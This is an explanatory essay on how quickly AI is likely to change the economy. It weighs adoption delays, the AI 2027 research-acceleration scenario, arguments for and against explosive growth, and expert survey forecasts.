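The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a long chain of events separates an increase in AI's abilities from its effect on society. They call AI a "normal" technology because they expect it to change society as earlier powerful technologies did, through people deciding how to use it. They do not mean that AI will be unimportant or that its effects will be predictable.

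One premise of their argument is that inventing a better model is different from building something useful with it. In a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 completed more tasks, and did them better, than consultants without it when the tasks were within the model's abilities. On tasks beyond its abilities, they did substantially worse. AI has improved a great deal since then, but every profession still has to find out where it can rely on the latest models.

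They also distinguish a working product from a widely used one. Better models do not change the privacy rules that probably keep many medical secretaries from using AI.

The pace of adoption then depends on how quickly people and institutions change. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, now partly accepts this. In an interview quoted in TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026), he said he had underestimated the economy's inertia, because people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way.

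The last premise is that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. A company may need a permit, insurance or a customer's trust, and an AI can't get any of these by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the limits to hold even if AI learns to improve itself, and they think society should keep many of them in place.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe their central thesis as a very weak claim. But a chain of many steps can still happen quickly. The forecast that change will take decades rests on the premises about institutions and outside limits, and much of the support for those premises comes from earlier technologies such as electricity. Someone who thinks AI differs from those technologies in the relevant ways can accept the whole chain and still expect change within years.

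Lambert, an AI researcher, expects AI to take about 50 years to spread through society, even though its abilities are improving quickly. The industrial revolutions gave ordinary people cheap clothes, indoor plumbing and better lighting, while AI has so far given most people few new physical goods. Lambert thinks it very likely that an average American's home, appliances and relationships will look similar in 50 years. But he also says AI is becoming as fundamental as electricity for knowledge work, which he puts at roughly half of the American economy.

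### The case for years

People who expect faster change point out that AI is software, so a new model can reach every existing user on the day of its release, without new wires or factories. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

Narayanan and Kapoor's side replies that reorganizing work is harder than signing up for an AI tool. Data on the share of American work hours assisted by generative AI support this view. The share rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, or about 1.25 percentage points a year. At that pace it would reach about 12% by the end of 2030. The median forecast among the experts Tetlock and Karger asked was 18%, which would require faster growth.

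Adoption can be much quicker when a tool suddenly becomes good enough. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Some of the rise may reflect mathematicians becoming more open about using AI, and only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Still, few professions have changed their habits so much in four months. Mathematicians, like many programmers and writers but unlike surgeons, can try a new model without a permit or a new building.

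Another argument is that capable AI, unlike any earlier technology, could help to install itself. An AI that could learn a firm's procedures from its documents, adapt its software and train its staff would do much of the reorganizing that factory owners had to do for electric motors. On this view, the long delays for steam and electricity are weak evidence of how quickly AI as capable as a skilled employee would spread. Today's AI can already do parts of this work, but it is too early to know how much time this saves across a whole organization.

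#### AI research

The argument in *AI 2027* depends mostly on AI speeding up AI research. Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over first the coding and then the research at a leading AI company during 2027, and each generation of AI helps build the next one faster. By the end of the year, the company has AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Governments then create special economic zones, without the usual bureaucracy, where AI directs the construction of robots and factories.

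An AI company can use its own models for research as soon as they work, without persuading a hospital or a bank to buy them. This avoids several of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, at least at first. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI could therefore improve very quickly inside companies while outsiders see little change in the economy.

However, research is itself slowed by the time it takes to train large models and to manufacture the chips that experiments need. Once the company has its new AI, it still needs permission to use it outside the company. *AI 2027* addresses that problem with special economic zones, but this assumes that governments will remove the obstacles quickly. Competition between countries could push them to do so, while public opposition to data centers and job losses could slow them down.

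Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of diffusion as one of three central disputes in AI forecasting, and doubt that more of the current kind of data will settle it. We would expect fast adoption with little effect on national productivity whether AI were going to change the economy slowly or were at the start of a J-curve. The best test would be how quickly organizations change once they have AI that can do most of the work of installing itself.

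### Explosive growth

The most dramatic forecasts concern economic growth. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson considered whether AI could raise growth from about 3% a year to 30%.

The reasoning builds on Kremer's feedback loop between people and ideas, which stopped once richer families no longer had more children. If AI can do the work of researchers, the loop can restart. Extra output pays for more computers, the computers do more research, and the research raises output again. A company can build a data center in a few years, whereas a new researcher takes more than 20 years to grow up and train.

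Restarting the loop does not guarantee faster and faster growth, because ideas may keep getting harder to find. A simple version of the problem is:

growth rate of technology = c × R / A^h

Here R is research effort, A is the level of technology, c is a constant and h measures how quickly research gets harder. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology lets society afford k% more research. R is then proportional to A^k, which gives:

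growth rate of technology = constant × A^(k − h)

Growth speeds up if k is larger than h and slows down if k is smaller. Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the American economy imply that h is about 3.

If AI replaces researchers but nobody else, k is probably too small to keep growth from slowing. With a fixed number of workers, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% at first and by about 1.5% once firms have bought more equipment. If research gets a fixed share of output, its funding also rises by about 1.5%, so k is about 1.5, half of what is needed. But k could be higher if each computer also got much better at research, as computers running AI have so far.

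The result changes if AI can do production work as well. Firms could then keep adding machines without running short of workers to operate them, so output and research could keep growing even between improvements in technology. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which growth becomes hyperbolic when AI automates both production and research. The strongest argument for explosive growth therefore depends on AI replacing factory and construction workers as well as scientists.

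### Bottlenecks

The economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's report and thought 30% growth very unlikely. His main objection is that the tasks we are worst at limit the whole economy. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine. Such machines have made corn so cheap that further improvements barely affect total output. Agriculture was once about half of the American economy and is now a couple of percent. Most of the remaining work has been harder to improve, such as repairing windows and treating broken legs.

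A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of human work, and AI takes over 90 of those hours at almost no cost. The workers can now make ten times as much, because each product needs only ten hours of their time. They can't make more than that, however good AI gets at its 90 hours. If AI takes over a share s of the work, the largest possible gain is:

1 / (1 − s)

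| Share of work AI takes over | Largest gain in output per worker | Yearly growth if the gain takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.8% |
| 90% | 10 times | 9.6% |
| 99% | 100 times | 20% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 times | 32% |

Growth of 30% a year for 25 years would multiply output about 700 times. In this example, AI would have to take over all but about one seven-hundredth of the work, which is a good reason to doubt that such growth could last for decades. It is a weaker reason to doubt a shorter boom, since taking over 90% of the work in 25 years would still produce growth several times faster than today's.

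The example assumes that people can't replace the hard tasks with easy ones. They might instead buy more of whatever AI makes cheap, which would raise the limit. On the other hand, even when machines can do a task, adding more machines doesn't always produce more of what people want. Jones points out that self-driving cars would save the driver's time, but a million more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster. That would require inventing faster transport, and invention has bottlenecks too. If an AI physicist needs a larger particle accelerator to test its theories, it will have to wait for people or machines to build one.

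Davidson replies to Jones that output could rise enormously before bottlenecks took over. Average output per person in the world was about $10,000 a year, and some people consume more than $1 million. Giving everyone that much would take a hundredfold increase, or about 18 years of 30% growth, and could be done with goods that already exist. But rich people spend part of their money on well-placed land and other people's time, and there isn't enough of either for everyone to have as much. Davidson is more convincing on expert services. AI could give everyone as much medical advice, teaching and legal help as they wanted, and could guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. Where the law requires a licensed professional, that person could approve the AI's work.

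They also disagree about how to use history. Davidson had noted that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise might be possible. Jones objected that the ratio depends on very uncertain ancient growth rates, and that history shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson accepted that the ratio was uncertain, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss growth of 3%. The reply shows that we shouldn't rule out explosive growth just because it would be unprecedented, but it gives no reason to think such growth is likely.

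### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public, using three scenarios for AI ability by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now. The 69 economists gave this a 14% chance on average. They gave 47% to a "moderate" scenario, in which AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days, and 39% to a "slow" one.

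The table shows median forecasts of yearly American economic growth in 2045–49.

| Group | All scenarios considered | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median is close to 30%. Economists who expected modest growth most often cited slow and uneven diffusion, with electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

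These forecasts may be too low for the rapid scenario. They imply that in 2050, 20 years after AI had surpassed people at most tasks, the economy would be only 25% larger than the economists otherwise expect. The economists also expect about 6% fewer people in the labor force in that case, so output per worker would be about a third higher. In the bottleneck example, AI could produce that gain by taking over another quarter of the work. Regulation and habit might hold AI back that much for 20 years, but that would be a remarkable delay if AI were as cheap and reliable as the scenario says.

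Experts on the other panel expect somewhat more growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted growth of 5% in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. In developing economies, they expected growth to stay close to 6%, about its average in the 2000s. Some thought AI would remove the factory jobs that have usually made poor countries richer.

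The experts also doubted that new AI-designed treatments would soon do much to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, because poverty and weak health systems already keep people from getting treatment. Even so, they expected half a million deaths from these diseases in 2050 under rapid progress, compared with 1.65 million under slow progress.

In a survey, Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differed over how soon it would arrive. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. The survey is better evidence about economists than about the wider debate, since few economists were confident of rapid progress and, apart from the public, none of the groups surveyed was very large.

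### Adding up the delays

A simple forecast starts with the date when AI reaches a given ability, then adds the time until about half of workplaces or workers use it and the lag between that point and large gains in productivity.

The expert panel's 25%, 50% and 75% dates for AGI, as the panel defines it, can serve as estimates of when the ability will arrive. Earlier cases can supply the other two terms, which are the time a technology takes to spread and the further time before large productivity gains. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and less than four years later 45% of American workers used generative AI. The personal computer took 12 years from IBM's 1981 model to reach a similar share, and large productivity gains followed two years later. Electric motors took 37 years from Edison's first sales of power to supply half the power in American factories, but large productivity gains followed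 almost immediately. British steam power caught up with water power in 1830, about 20 years before its largest effect on productivity.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow | Slow minus fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 | 26 years |
| Time until about half use it | 4 years | 12 years | 37 years | 33 years |
| Lag before large productivity gains | 1 year | 2 years | 20 years | 19 years |
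| Large gains begin | 2044 | 2064 | 2122 | 78 years |

People often say that electricity took about 40 years to raise productivity, but most of those years passed before electric motors supplied half of factory power. Using the full 40 years as the lag between adoption and productivity gains would therefore count the years of adoption twice.

Adoption time affects the forecast most. The date of AGI would matter slightly more if the fast case used 2030, the median in the AI Futures Project survey, because the range of AGI dates would then be 35 years. But adoption and the productivity lag together would still account for a range of 52 years, so someone certain that AGI would arrive in 2030 could expect large gains to begin anywhere from 2035 to 2087.

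The slow total is probably too late, because the three periods overlap. Firms are already reorganizing around today's AI, and many will be able to switch to a better model with a software update. The date would also be earlier if AI that falls short of the panel's definition produced large gains, or if AGI sped up its own adoption.

The fast adoption time has the opposite problem, because it counts everyone who uses AI for work, however little. The share of work hours that AI assists is much lower, at 6.3%. If that share keeps rising by about 1.25 percentage points a year, it will take about 35 years to reach half of all hours, almost as long as electric motors took to supply half of factory power.
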